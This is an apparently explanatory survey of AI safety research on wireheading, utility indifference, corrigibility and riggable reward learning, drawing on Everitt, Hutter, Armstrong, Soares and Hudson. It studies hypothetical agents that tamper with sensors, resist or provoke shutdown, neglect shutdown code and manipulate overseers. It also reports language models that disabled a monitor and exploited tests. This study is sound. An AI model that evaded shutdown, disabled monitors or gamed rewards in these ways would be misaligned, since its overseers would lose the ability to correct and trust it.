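The theorem also supports taking readings at face value. Everitt and Hutter assume that a sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. A constrained agent has no incentive to tamper, so the reward it observes should be the inner reward. They concede that the agent might still delude itself by accident, or that someone else might interfere with its sensor.

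The agent only has to look up probabilities in B and C to apply the test. Designers do not have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or find out how the agent's internal state represents the sensor.

### The experiment

To check the theory, Everitt and Hutter programmed a toy world with 20 states, combining five inner states with four sensor settings: accurate, sign reversed, fixed at −3 and fixed at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. They built ten candidate utility functions from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and used a prior that favoured the simpler ones. The agent could move directly to any state.

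The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The constrained agent inferred C(u) to high precision from two states known to be honest. Under most parameter settings, only honest states passed its test. States with a reversed sensor usually failed because the prior was not symmetric between rewards and their opposites.

The experiment confirms the algebra under favourable conditions. Everitt and Hutter calculated B from the same ten utility functions and from exact knowledge of each state's sensor setting. An agent without this information would have to learn B from experience and would get some of it wrong.

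### Where the prior comes from

The test needs a C that agrees with B in honest states. In their appendix, Everitt and Hutter prefer to derive C from B. Designers choose a few states in which they are sure the sensor is honest, perhaps by running the agent under supervision, and find the C(u) that reproduces the agent's reward predictions there.

In the chess example, one honest loss is enough to determine C(u1). The agent predicts a reading of −1 with probability 2/3, and only u1 gives that reading, so C(u1) must be 2/3. The neutral position would not help, because both functions give it the value 0. In general, each reading r in each trusted state s gives a linear equation in which B(r|s) equals the sum of C(u) over the functions that give s the value r. Designers can solve these equations by least squares. They need at least as many trusted states as the number of functions divided by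 the number of reward levels. The experiment had ten functions and seven levels, so it needed at least two trusted states, and two well-chosen ones were enough.

Any mistakes in B therefore carry over to C. If the agent's model wrongly gives a 90% chance of a reading of 1 after an honest loss, the method sets C(u2) to 0.9, and the constrained agent tries to lose.

Alternatively, the designer can write down C(u) and derive B from it. This guarantees that the two agree, but the designer has to specify how each state distorts the inner reward, which Everitt and Hutter fear is too hard in most settings. A designer who could do this would hardly need the test, because the agent could use the same information to maximise the expected inner reward directly.

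Some knowledge of this kind is necessary. In a 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's regret, the true reward it loses by not knowing which world it is in. They prove that if any true reward function and any distortion are possible, no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. For every world, there is another in which all the true rewards are reversed and the distortion reverses them back. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and can't tell them apart, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Value reinforcement learning escapes this result only because the designers guarantee that the reward is undistorted in certain states and limit the candidate utility functions.

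A further risk arises if one of the candidate utility functions sets a state's value to whatever the sensor reports. Every reading fits this function, so no reading can count against it. The no-wireheading theorem still holds, but the agent may now value a false reading for its own sake. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to admit only functions that do not depend on the sensor's state. If the functions depend on it by at most a small amount ε, the agent can gain no more than ε by deluding itself.

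### Harmless actions that fail

The test requires exact equality in every state the action could lead to, so harmless actions can fail it. If the designers had estimated C(u1) at 0.6 instead of 2/3, C would assign probability 0.4 to a reading of 1 after an honest loss, while B would still assign it 1/3. The agent then couldn't choose an honest loss, even when losing was the right thing to do.

Ordinary noise has the same effect. Suppose the sensor misreports a loss 5% of the time, turning 1 into −1 or −1 into 1. The probability that it reads 1 is then 0.95 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.35. C still predicts 1/3 because it doesn't account for errors, so the action fails. An action also fails if it has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the sensor at 1. The theory assumes that at least one action passes, but in a complicated world perhaps none would.

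Everitt and Hutter leave open how far designers can relax the condition. Tolerating some inconsistency would allow many harmless actions that the strict condition rules out, but it would also allow any tampering that stays within the tolerance.

### A random sensor that passes

Some false sensors pass even the exact test. For example, a device could ignore the principal and, after a loss, report 1 a third of the time and −1 two thirds of the time. B and C would then agree perfectly, although the readings would carry no information about the goal.

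Everitt and Hutter's delusion functions are not random, so the device falls slightly outside their model, and whether it meets the consistency condition depends on how it is added. The device passes if the agent's description of the state leaves the reading undetermined. But if a coin toss first sets the sensor permanently to 1 or −1, and the description includes the setting, then B(1|s) is 1 in one possible state and 0 in the other, so the action fails. One relaxation that Everitt and Hutter suggest studying, which requires agreement only on average over states, would allow this second version too.

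When the agent acts only once, the device gives it no advantage, because a loss is worth −1/3 with or without the device and the neutral position is still better. Everitt and Hutter prove their theorem only for this case and leave sequences of actions to future work.

Suppose the agent now has a second choice to make. It plays a practice game, sees its reward, and then plays a match with ten times the stakes and no reward signal. A loss in the match is worth −10 under u1 and 10 under u2, and a neutral result is worth 0 under both. The agent judges its choice in the match by the beliefs it holds then, as the sandwich drone in *value learners and wireheading* had to.

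- Neutral practice game: the agent learns nothing. Losing the match would be worth 2/3 × (−10) + 1/3 × 10, or about −3.3, so it plays for a neutral result again and scores 0 in total.
- Practice loss with an honest sensor: the practice game costs 1/3. With probability 1/3 the reading is 1, the agent becomes sure of u2, and it loses the match for 10. Otherwise it becomes sure of u1 and takes the neutral result for 0. The total is −1/3 + 10/3 = 3.
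- Practice loss with the random device: by the agent's formula, each reading has the same probability and the same effect on its beliefs as before, so the total is again 3.

The agent would now give up as much as 3 units of utility to install the device if no honest sensor were available. If both were available but keeping the principal watching reduced utility by 0.1, it would choose the device. But the device's reading is unrelated to the true goal. One time in three, it would lead the agent to deliberately lose a match when losing is really worth about −3.3, so the plan's true expected value is −1/3 − 10/9, or about −1.4.

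The proof fails when it averages the agent's beliefs over the possible readings. In the one-shot case, the outcome is the same whatever the reading, so only the average matters. Here the agent loses the match after one reading but not the other, so it also matters which function each reading favours. Consistency still limits the damage, because the device's readings have the same probabilities as honest ones and change the agent's beliefs in the same way. The device can therefore never be worth more to the agent than an honest sensor that costs the same. The agent would have expected 1 + 10 = 11 from the sensor fixed at 1, which the test rules out.

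Everitt and Hutter expect a constrained agent to prefer honest signals anyway, because altering a signal can never make it more informative. They are right about the signal, but this agent would be just as certain of its goal after a random reading as after an honest one. It could tell the two apart only if it knew how the reading depends on the inner reward. It would then learn nothing from the device and value the plan at −1/3, compared with 3 for the honest sensor. But that knowledge requires the same description of each state's sensor that Everitt and Hutter feared designers could not supply.

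## Making the agent indifferent to changes in its goal

Armstrong also proposed a design that does not use probabilities over utility functions. The agent pursues one utility function at a time, and its designers replace that function whenever their learning procedure requires it. At each replacement, the agent receives a fixed amount of utility, positive or negative, that cancels any gain or loss from the change. Armstrong presented this in 2015 as a rougher design, but one he could write down. The idea began in 2010 as a way to destroy a dangerous AI.

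### The detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would foresee this and take control of the explosives, or of the person, before it did anything suspicious. Designers could remove that motive by making the AI value its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection. But they would have to know how much the AI valued defection, and if they knew that, they could make it place no value on defection instead.

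Armstrong's solution needs only a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives with very high probability. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let E1 be the worlds in this group where the explosives go off and E0 the worlds where they don't, and let U(E) be the average utility of a set of worlds. Every world in E1 then gets the new utility

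u − U(E1) + U(E0),

while the worlds in E0 keep their old one. If the destroyed worlds average 2 and the surviving worlds average 10, each destroyed world gains 8, and both groups now average 10. The AI has nothing to gain by changing the probability of the explosion. The designers, meanwhile, have not needed to understand u.

Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement because the AI cannot work out its result in advance. If the AI became certain that the explosives would go off, E0 would have probability zero, and calculating its average would mean dividing zero by zero.

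In the 2015 paper, Armstrong retells the idea with an off button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire. A random event on the wire has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. After the correction, the AI acts as if the signal will be blocked, although it knows this is very unlikely. Armstrong thinks this is safer than making the AI believe nobody will ever press the button, because a false belief could have unpredictable effects in a very intelligent system.

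Acting as if something false were true can still lead the AI to make bad decisions. Suppose someone offers the AI a bet in which it gains 1 unit of utility if the signal is blocked and loses 1,000 if the signal gets through. The correction cancels the loss, so the AI accepts.

### From one utility function to another

Armstrong later saw that the same correction could cover a change of goal. When the agent receives a signal to replace u with v, its new utility becomes

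v − E(v|change) + E(u|no change).

E(v|change) is the utility the agent expects, measured by v, once it pursues v. E(u|no change) is the utility it would have expected, measured by u, if a random event had blocked the signal and the agent had kept pursuing u. The agent calculates both numbers at the moment of the change, and they stay constant from then on. Constants from earlier changes carry over. The utility functions must be bounded, or the agent must at least be unable to produce unlimited utility.

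Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 under u and would expect 3 under v. When its goal changes from u to v, its new utility is v − 3 + 10, or v + 7. The agent then expects 3 + 7 = 10, the same as before the change. Adding 7 to the utility of every outcome does not change how the outcomes rank, so the agent now chooses as any v-maximiser would.

The same sum shows why the agent has no reason to steer towards an easy goal. Let w be a utility function under which the agent would expect 50.

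| Change | Expected score by the new function | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From u to v | 3 | +7 | 10 |
| From u to w, an easier goal | 50 | −40 | 10 |
| From u to v, after the agent has made v easier to satisfy | 8 | +2 | 10 |

Armstrong proves each of these results as a lemma, along with one about timing. Suppose the agent can raise u by 2 now or by 5 later, but knows that its goal will change in the meantime. It waits, because the term E(u|no change) includes the 5 it would have gained if it had kept its goal. Then its goal changes, and it never raises u by either amount. Before a change, the agent always behaves like a u-maximiser that expects to remain one.

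His first attempt at the rule failed. The forum post *Proper value learning through indifference* starts with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a donation to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If somebody else gives £9 to the malaria charity, the donor loses nothing by switching to Oxfam. By analogy, the first rule compensated the agent for its expected loss as measured by the old function, u. But suppose the new function, v, is u minus 10. The agent would behave the same under either function, so the rule gives it no compensation, but it would resist the change because it would score 10 less afterwards. If v were u plus 10, it would give up as much as 10 units to bring the change about. Subtracting E(v|change), which is on v's own scale, removes the problem.

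Armstrong and O'Rourke's survey *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) applies the correction to a robot at a concert venue. The robot is meant to give wristbands to visitors old enough to drink, then work at the bar, where it earns reward by serving people who wear one. Without the correction, it gives everyone a wristband. A corrective reward when the robot moves to the bar cancels whatever it would gain there from the extra wristbands, so it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

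### Planning with the current reward function

A designer can also change how the agent plans instead of correcting its rewards. In current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber (2007), the agent scores each imagined future by its current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. The agent gains nothing by switching to a function that is easy to satisfy, because the extra reward would not count under its current one.

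Whether the agent accepts correction also depends on how it predicts its own future behaviour. An agent that foresees how a later reward function would change its behaviour has a reason to protect its current one. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to reverse earlier plans when the goal changes. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would always pursue its current reward function.

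Everitt and colleagues compare the two in a small grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks by mistake. A user standing in the grid corrects the function if the agent passes them. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | Tampering | Correction by the user | What it collects |
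|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both rewards to +1 | Avoids it | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | None | Avoids it | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | None | Does not avoid it | Diamonds |

Only the TI-ignoring agent does what the designers intended. But it does not value the correction, and it would do no more to prevent an accident that scrambled its reward function than to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice of design depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to the user's corrections matters more.

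These results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent might change its goal to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must score states of the world, not later versions of itself. For the TI-considering agent, changes to the function must also reveal nothing about how the world works, or the agent might tamper with the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

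An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), describes a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, the program can give itself a utility function that always returns 1. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. The TI-considering agent meets this condition, and it walks around the user to go on collecting rocks. An agent that is safe in this sense can be hard to correct, so the conclusion is reassuring only if the designers got the utility function right the first time.

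Some ordinary learning algorithms are already indifferent to interruptions. Arbital's online reference article *Utility indifference* explains a 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available next, so being forced to stop there does not lower the value it learns. Sarsa, a related algorithm, learns from the action that actually followed and may come to avoid places where people interrupt it, but a small modification fixes this. The result covers agents that cannot modify themselves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and describes what they learn in the limit, so it does not extend to every deployed agent.

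### No reason to keep the update mechanism

An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, including an attempt to shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, test indifference against this standard. Their agent has a normal utility function and a shutdown function that takes over when someone presses a button. They want the agent to shut down when the button is pressed, to neither prevent nor cause the press, to build only successors that also obey shutdown requests, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

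A fixed reward for shutting down is not enough to make the agent indifferent to the shutdown button. If the reward is too low, the agent will use resources to keep people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. An indifference correction adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. But this also leaves the agent with no reason to make sure its shutdown behaviour keeps working.

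Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose it expects 10 by its normal function and 3 by its shutdown function if the machines will halt on command, so the correction is +7. Leaving out the halting code saves a little effort and raises the normal score to 10.01. If someone then presses the button, the machines keep running and the shutdown function gives −997. The correction rises to 1,007.01, so the agent's total is 10.01 whether or not the button is pressed, and it leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the harm.

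The same reasoning applies to the agent's own parts and successors. Armstrong concedes that an indifferent AI may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. The AI also has no reason to keep the correction itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would expect neither gain nor loss from deleting the corrective term, and they suggest that changing the term slightly would make it more stable. In 2010, Armstrong expected that an indifferent AI that rewrote itself would usually choose another indifferent utility function, but he warned that this was not guaranteed.

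It is unclear how far the objection applies to Armstrong's own version. Soares and colleagues, one of whom is Armstrong, state that his version avoids this failure and that the bad gambles are its only remaining problem. Armstrong is less confident in his 2015 paper, where he lists neglected update machinery and non-updating subagents as problems that a small tweak might solve. He also proves a lemma that the agent is indifferent to any action that affects only the future goal, and leaving out the halting code is almost exactly such an action.

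Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He calls this a feature of the set-up, because an agent that gave weight to v before the change would again have a preference about which v it received. His remedy is again to add separate incentives, here to maintain the button. Soares and colleagues doubt that the flaw is so easy to repair, since compensating the agent for harm done under the second function is central to the method. They also point out that nobody has said how many resources an agent should devote to keeping itself correctable. With no limit, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

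Some recent proposals drop the balancing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utilities in strict order and puts the ordinary task last, so no gain on the task can outweigh a loss in a higher-ranked utility. One of the higher utilities can reward keeping the button working. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the current task, and requires that blocking it always be worse than allowing it. A strict ranking would make the agent keep the halting code in the machinery, but it also comes close to making the agent do whatever it takes to keep it there.

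### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found another fault in how their correction defines "no change". The correction gives the agent the utility it would expect under its normal function, given that nobody presses the button. The agent can influence that expectation by arranging when the button gets pressed.

Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the correction would give the agent 10 after tails as well. Its expected total would rise to 10, so it builds the arm. An agent that could not reach the button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that its programmers would press the button.

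Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. The agent would consider what would have happened without the press, rather than what an unpressed button indicates. Armstrong's random event already does this in the coin example, although neither paper works through it. His 2010 rule compares worlds with the same history up to the event, and the coin has landed by then. After tails, the agent receives what a blocked signal would have been worth after tails, which is 0. The arm therefore gains the agent nothing, and both options are worth 5.

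Arbital describes another repair, which gives the two utility functions fixed weights, such as 0.75 for normal operation and 0.25 for shutdown, regardless of how likely the button press is. The agent could then buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps Armstrong's idea of crediting the agent with what it would have achieved under its old goal, but gives the credit when the agent chooses an action rather than when its goal changes. The construction has three steps.

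- The agent gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on other ways of preventing updates.
- Each action earns an immediate reward equal to the long-run value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.
- Choosing to accept updates earns a small bonus.

In Hudson's example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to a button that disables the requests. Suppose that if the agent refuses requests, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 9. Under the new goal, the direct route is still worth 10 if the agent refuses requests, but 10 plus the bonus if it accepts them. The detour is worth at most 9 plus the bonus, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts requests. It earns the bonus whether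 or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Hudson proves that the new goal does not reduce the agent's performance as long as no update arrives, provided that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent holds. An extension penalises the agent for creating successor agents that resist correction, by more than it could gain from creating them. But the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson's main argument against banning harmful actions one by one is that designers can't list them all.

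The objection about the update mechanism also still applies in part. The agent calculates its rewards as if it will refuse every update, so it places no value on a working update channel. If dismantling the channel yielded useful parts, an agent with the new goal would have a reason to dismantle it, just as an agent with Armstrong's would. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

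In grid worlds, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended. One alternative Hudson tested, a large reward for being updated, worked nearly as well in a fruit-picking task. However, agents given this reward would pass over ripe fruit beside them to reach the supervised unripe fruit that would get them corrected.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed such a plan. When the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When it also described their goal as the transformed version of passing the tests, the figure fell to 1.0%. They still exploited the tests in 92.2% of cases, because the transformation makes a goal correctable without improving it. The new goal was given only in the prompt,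 so the experiment shows that the models could follow such a goal when told to, but not whether training would instil it.

### Accepting values without seeking them

One reader of Armstrong's forum post objected that his design is hardly value learning, since the AI merely stays passive while people force-feed it values. The Cake or Death example supports this objection. Suppose the agent's present utility function is an even mixture of cake and death, so that killing three people is worth 1.5, and its programmer will announce the correct function tomorrow. If she says "cake", the agent will expect 1 and receive a correction of +0.5. If she says "death", it will expect 3 and receive a correction of −1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 whatever she says, the same as killing three people today. If waiting reduces utility even slightly, the agent kills them today. Under Armstrong's formula with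 probabilities, the agent asked when it could not foresee the answer, because asking was worth 2.

Armstrong replied that a strong desire for better values would be dangerous, because designers cannot predict how an AI would satisfy it. For the same reason, he keeps any incentive to learn in a separate module. The same reader worried that the AI would also submit to a saboteur. Armstrong answered that it would accept only the changes its designers had specified, such as those resulting from certain conversations with certain people, and would resist all others. His rule leaves the choice of those changes to the designers, so if they choose a foolish procedure for updating values, the agent will follow it.

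Indifference may also be the wrong standard in an emergency. An indifferent agent that foresees its own plan causing a catastrophe has no reason to alert anyone who might stop it, unless its current goal gives it one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging a request may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to disaster.

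Another reader of the post asked why the AI could not treat the correct utility function as a fact about the world, as in the model of Abel and colleagues. Yudkowsky replied that this works only if nothing the AI can do affects what its designers have defined as the correct function, and that nobody yet knew how to write such a definition safely. Defining the function by the instructions programmers type into a field is much easier, but the AI can affect what they type.

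## Making the goal depend only on facts the agent cannot affect

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalise Yudkowsky's condition that the agent must be unable to affect which goal is correct. For example, if designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what that function is. But if they tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write one itself and put it in the envelope.

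### Histories, environments and learning processes

The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, which produce a complete history, h. An environment, μ, determines the probability of each next observation from the history so far and the agent's latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior probability for each. A reward function, R, assigns a score to each complete history.

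A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability P(R|h) to each reward function R at the end of each complete history h. The definition is deliberately broad and even covers an agent that writes down a goal of its own choice and then adopts it.

The agent values a policy π by the score it expects from whichever reward function it ends up with:

V(π) = sum over h of P(h|π) × (sum over R of P(R|h) × R(h)).

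This formula has the same structure as Dewey's and Armstrong's, so the agent can again raise its score by steering the learning process towards an easy goal. Two conditions on the learning process limit this.

A process is **uninfluenceable** if the designers could have written it as a rule about environments. There must be fixed probabilities Q(R|μ), saying how likely each reward function is to be correct in each environment, such that for every R and every history that could occur,

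P(R|h) = sum over μ of Q(R|μ) × P(μ|h).

The agent's observations then affect its goal only by telling it which environment it is in.

A process is **unriggable** if the agent cannot change the average reward function it ends with. Reward functions can be averaged value by value, so let A(h) be their average, weighted by their probabilities after h. From any partial history g, the sum over h of P(h|g,π) × A(h) must be the same for every policy π. This condition resembles Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, but it covers whole policies and applies to the average reward function, not to each probability separately.

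Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, take an uninfluenceable process and work out the probability that the agent expects R to have at the end:

sum over h of P(h|g,π) × (sum over μ of Q(R|μ) × P(μ|h)).

Summing over histories first gives, for each environment μ, Q(R|μ) times the probability that the agent expects to assign to μ at the end. The agent's policy does not determine which environment it is in, so by conservation of expected evidence that expected probability is P(μ|g). The total is the sum over μ of Q(R|μ) × P(μ|g). This sum does not depend on the policy π, so no policy can shift the probability of R or the average reward function.

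### A child asking for career advice

In the paper's main example, a child is choosing whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask one parent, and that parent's answer decides which. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks.

There are four possible environments. In BB both parents would say "banker", in BD the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", in DB the mother would say "doctor" and the father "banker", and in DD both would say "doctor". The learning rule stays the same, but its properties depend on the child's prior.

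| Prior | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four environments, 1/4 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

Under the first prior, the parents agree, and the child only learns what they agree on. Q assigns probability 1 to the banker function in BB and to the doctor function in DD.

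With the second prior, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the average reward function is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, and the process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues show that it is influenceable by supposing that a suitable Q exists and deriving a contradiction. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and the banker function is certain, so Q must give the banker function probability 1 in BD. If the father says "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and the doctor function is certain, so Q must also give the doctor function probability 1 in BD, which is impossible.

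With the third prior, the child picks a career by picking a parent, and the answer teaches the child nothing.

For other priors, the child gains 9 × (P(BD) − P(DB)) by asking the mother instead of the father. The process is unriggable only when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and uninfluenceable only when disagreement is impossible. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that unriggability is like a drug having no average effect in a medical trial, and uninfluenceability is like the drug having no effect on any patient. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half by the same amount meets only the first condition.

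New information can easily upset this kind of balance. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 forum post, a robot in the child's position finds a parent's diary. Suppose the robot starts with the second prior and learns from the diary that the mother will say "banker". Asking her is now worth 10, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the robot has a reason to choose her. With the first prior, the diary would also reveal what the father will say, and the robot would have no reason to prefer either parent. The definition of unriggable covers every partial history, so if the robot can find a diary, its process with the second prior was riggable from the start.

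### Playing chess to lose

The agent can exploit an unriggable process even without extra information. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function gives 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

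The agent has a 1/2 chance of ending up with each reward function whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when its own side loses. If it wins half its games when it tries to win and can lose almost all of them on purpose, its expected reward is 0.5 if it doesn't swap and nearly 1 if it does, so it swaps and then loses on purpose.

This works the same way as rewiring people to give the opposite of their true answers. The agent cannot affect how the coin lands, but it can change which goal the result stands for. After heads, an agent that did nothing wants white to win, while an agent that swapped wants black not to lose, so Q cannot assign a single goal to heads.

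### An uninfluenceable equivalent for every unriggable process

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process gives the same average reward function after every complete history. The uninfluenceable process may need a different set of environments and a different prior, but these must give every observation the same probability as before. An agent's score depends only on the probabilities of histories and on the average reward functions, so the same policies are best under both processes.

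The proof constructs the new process from the average reward function before anything has happened and the changes that each observation makes to that average. It gives each environment the starting average plus all the changes that the environment would produce, including those for actions the agent never takes. The new prior treats the responses to different actions as independent, and the expected change after any action is zero because the original process is unriggable. The changes for actions not taken therefore average to zero, leaving only those the agent observes.

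For the child who gives all four environments equal probability, the starting average is half banker and half doctor. Hearing "banker" adds half the banker function and subtracts half the doctor function, and hearing "doctor" does the opposite. The paper also gives a second solution that works equally well.

| Environment | First equivalent | Its score | Second equivalent | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
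| BB | 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor | 14.5 | 2 × banker | 20 |
| BD or DB | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker | −3.5 | 2 × doctor | 2 |

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely. Averaging their functions in the first solution gives the banker function, since 3/2 and 1/2 average to 1, and −1/2 and 1/2 average to 0. The scores also match, since 14.5 and 5.5 average to 10. If she says "doctor", the scores −3.5 and 5.5 average to 1.

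Neither parent would recognise these goals as their own advice. In BB, where both parents recommend banking, the first equivalent penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor. The second gives the child no goal when the parents disagree. The child behaves the same way under both, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which facts it is supposed to be learning.

The 2021 post gives a more intuitive equivalent, in which a ghost has an opinion about the robot's career. The robot chooses a parent to ask, and the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. This version has only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might have, and the robot learns that opinion but cannot change it. The four possible histories have the same probabilities as before, but the other parent would now always have given the answer the robot hears.

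In some cases the equivalent must include environments that could not exist. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer counts, and then both answers are revealed, so the child knows exactly which environment it is in. In BD, the goal is banking if the child chose the mother and medicine if it chose the father, so Q cannot assign BD a single goal. The theorem still holds because the proof adds twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets probability 1/16, and the impossible ones balance out, so every observation keeps its original probability.

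Armstrong and colleagues do not work out an equivalent for the chess game, but a simple one exists. In it, a hidden fact settles whether white should win. If white should win, the coin lands heads when the agent does nothing and tails when the agent swaps. If not, the coin does the reverse. The coin still looks fair, and the agent's goal now depends only on the hidden fact. But the agent still swaps, because swapping puts it on the side it wants to lose. So we cannot use the theorem to certify that an unriggable process is safe. It shows only that someone could describe the agent's behaviour as learning about some world, perhaps one in which coins respond to the agent's choices.

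*Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier forum post, used a stricter definition: the goal had to depend only on the initial state of the world, and designers could replace that world only with a counterfactually equivalent one. In the post's example, an agent can wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random, and each reward function is equally likely whichever it does. A learning process that learns only from the human meets this definition, but one that also counts the random choice as learning does not, even though it is unriggable.

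### Learning the wrong fact

A learning process that is uninfluenceable in the actual world can still lead the agent to learn the wrong goal. A rule that sets the child's goal to the opposite of the mother's opinion is as uninfluenceable as one that follows her opinion. A goal that never changes is also uninfluenceable.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post introducing the paper, gives an example in which the more careful of two procedures fails. An AI is trying to learn whether humans prefer cake or death, and it meets two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. It could ask a guard at random and adopt the answer, or it could first work out for certain which guard is truthful and then adopt that guard's answer.

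The post argues that only the random question is a proper learning process. An AI following the careful procedure may be almost sure which guard is truthful and expect him to say "cake". If death is easier to maximise, the AI can stop investigating just before it is certain, or take control of the guard and make him say "death". An AI that asks a guard at random learns a real fact, which is what that guard says, but half the time that guard is the liar.

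A commenter on the post pointed out that the reward function can give the agent a reason to manipulate people. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that its goal is to make its human teacher smile. Nothing it does can change that goal, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concluded that the mathematical property does not provide the protection its name suggests. The objection is fair if designers expected the property to protect the teacher. The property only stops the agent from influencing which goal it learns, so designers still have to choose a reward function that does not reward manipulating people.

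### Giving up reward under every goal

An agent with a riggable learning process can do something worse than pick the easy goal. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| Reward function | Score after asking the mother | Score after asking the father |
|---|---|---|
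| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both functions. But asking the mother gives the child the banker function and a score of 9, while asking the father gives it the doctor function and a score of 1. The child compares these scores even though they are on different scales, so it asks the mother. It would do so even if the penalty for asking her were almost 9.

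Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if another policy would score higher under every reward function the agent might learn, whatever observations follow.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, described an agent that is deciding whether to give a person heroin. Its designers have made sure that asking first always scores higher than acting without asking. If the agent gives the heroin, it will see a look of ecstasy and adopt a reward function that gives 5 for giving heroin and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will adopt a function that gives −1 for giving heroin and 1 for asking. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the agent gives the heroin because that will earn it 5, while asking will earn it only 1. Shah found it odd that the agent knows in advance how each action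 will change its beliefs about the goal.

The paper states that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. This is easy to show if no policy can change the probability of any individual reward function. For each function, every outcome of the better policy scores above some threshold and every outcome of the worse policy scores below it. Both policies lead to each function with the same probability, so the better policy has the higher value.

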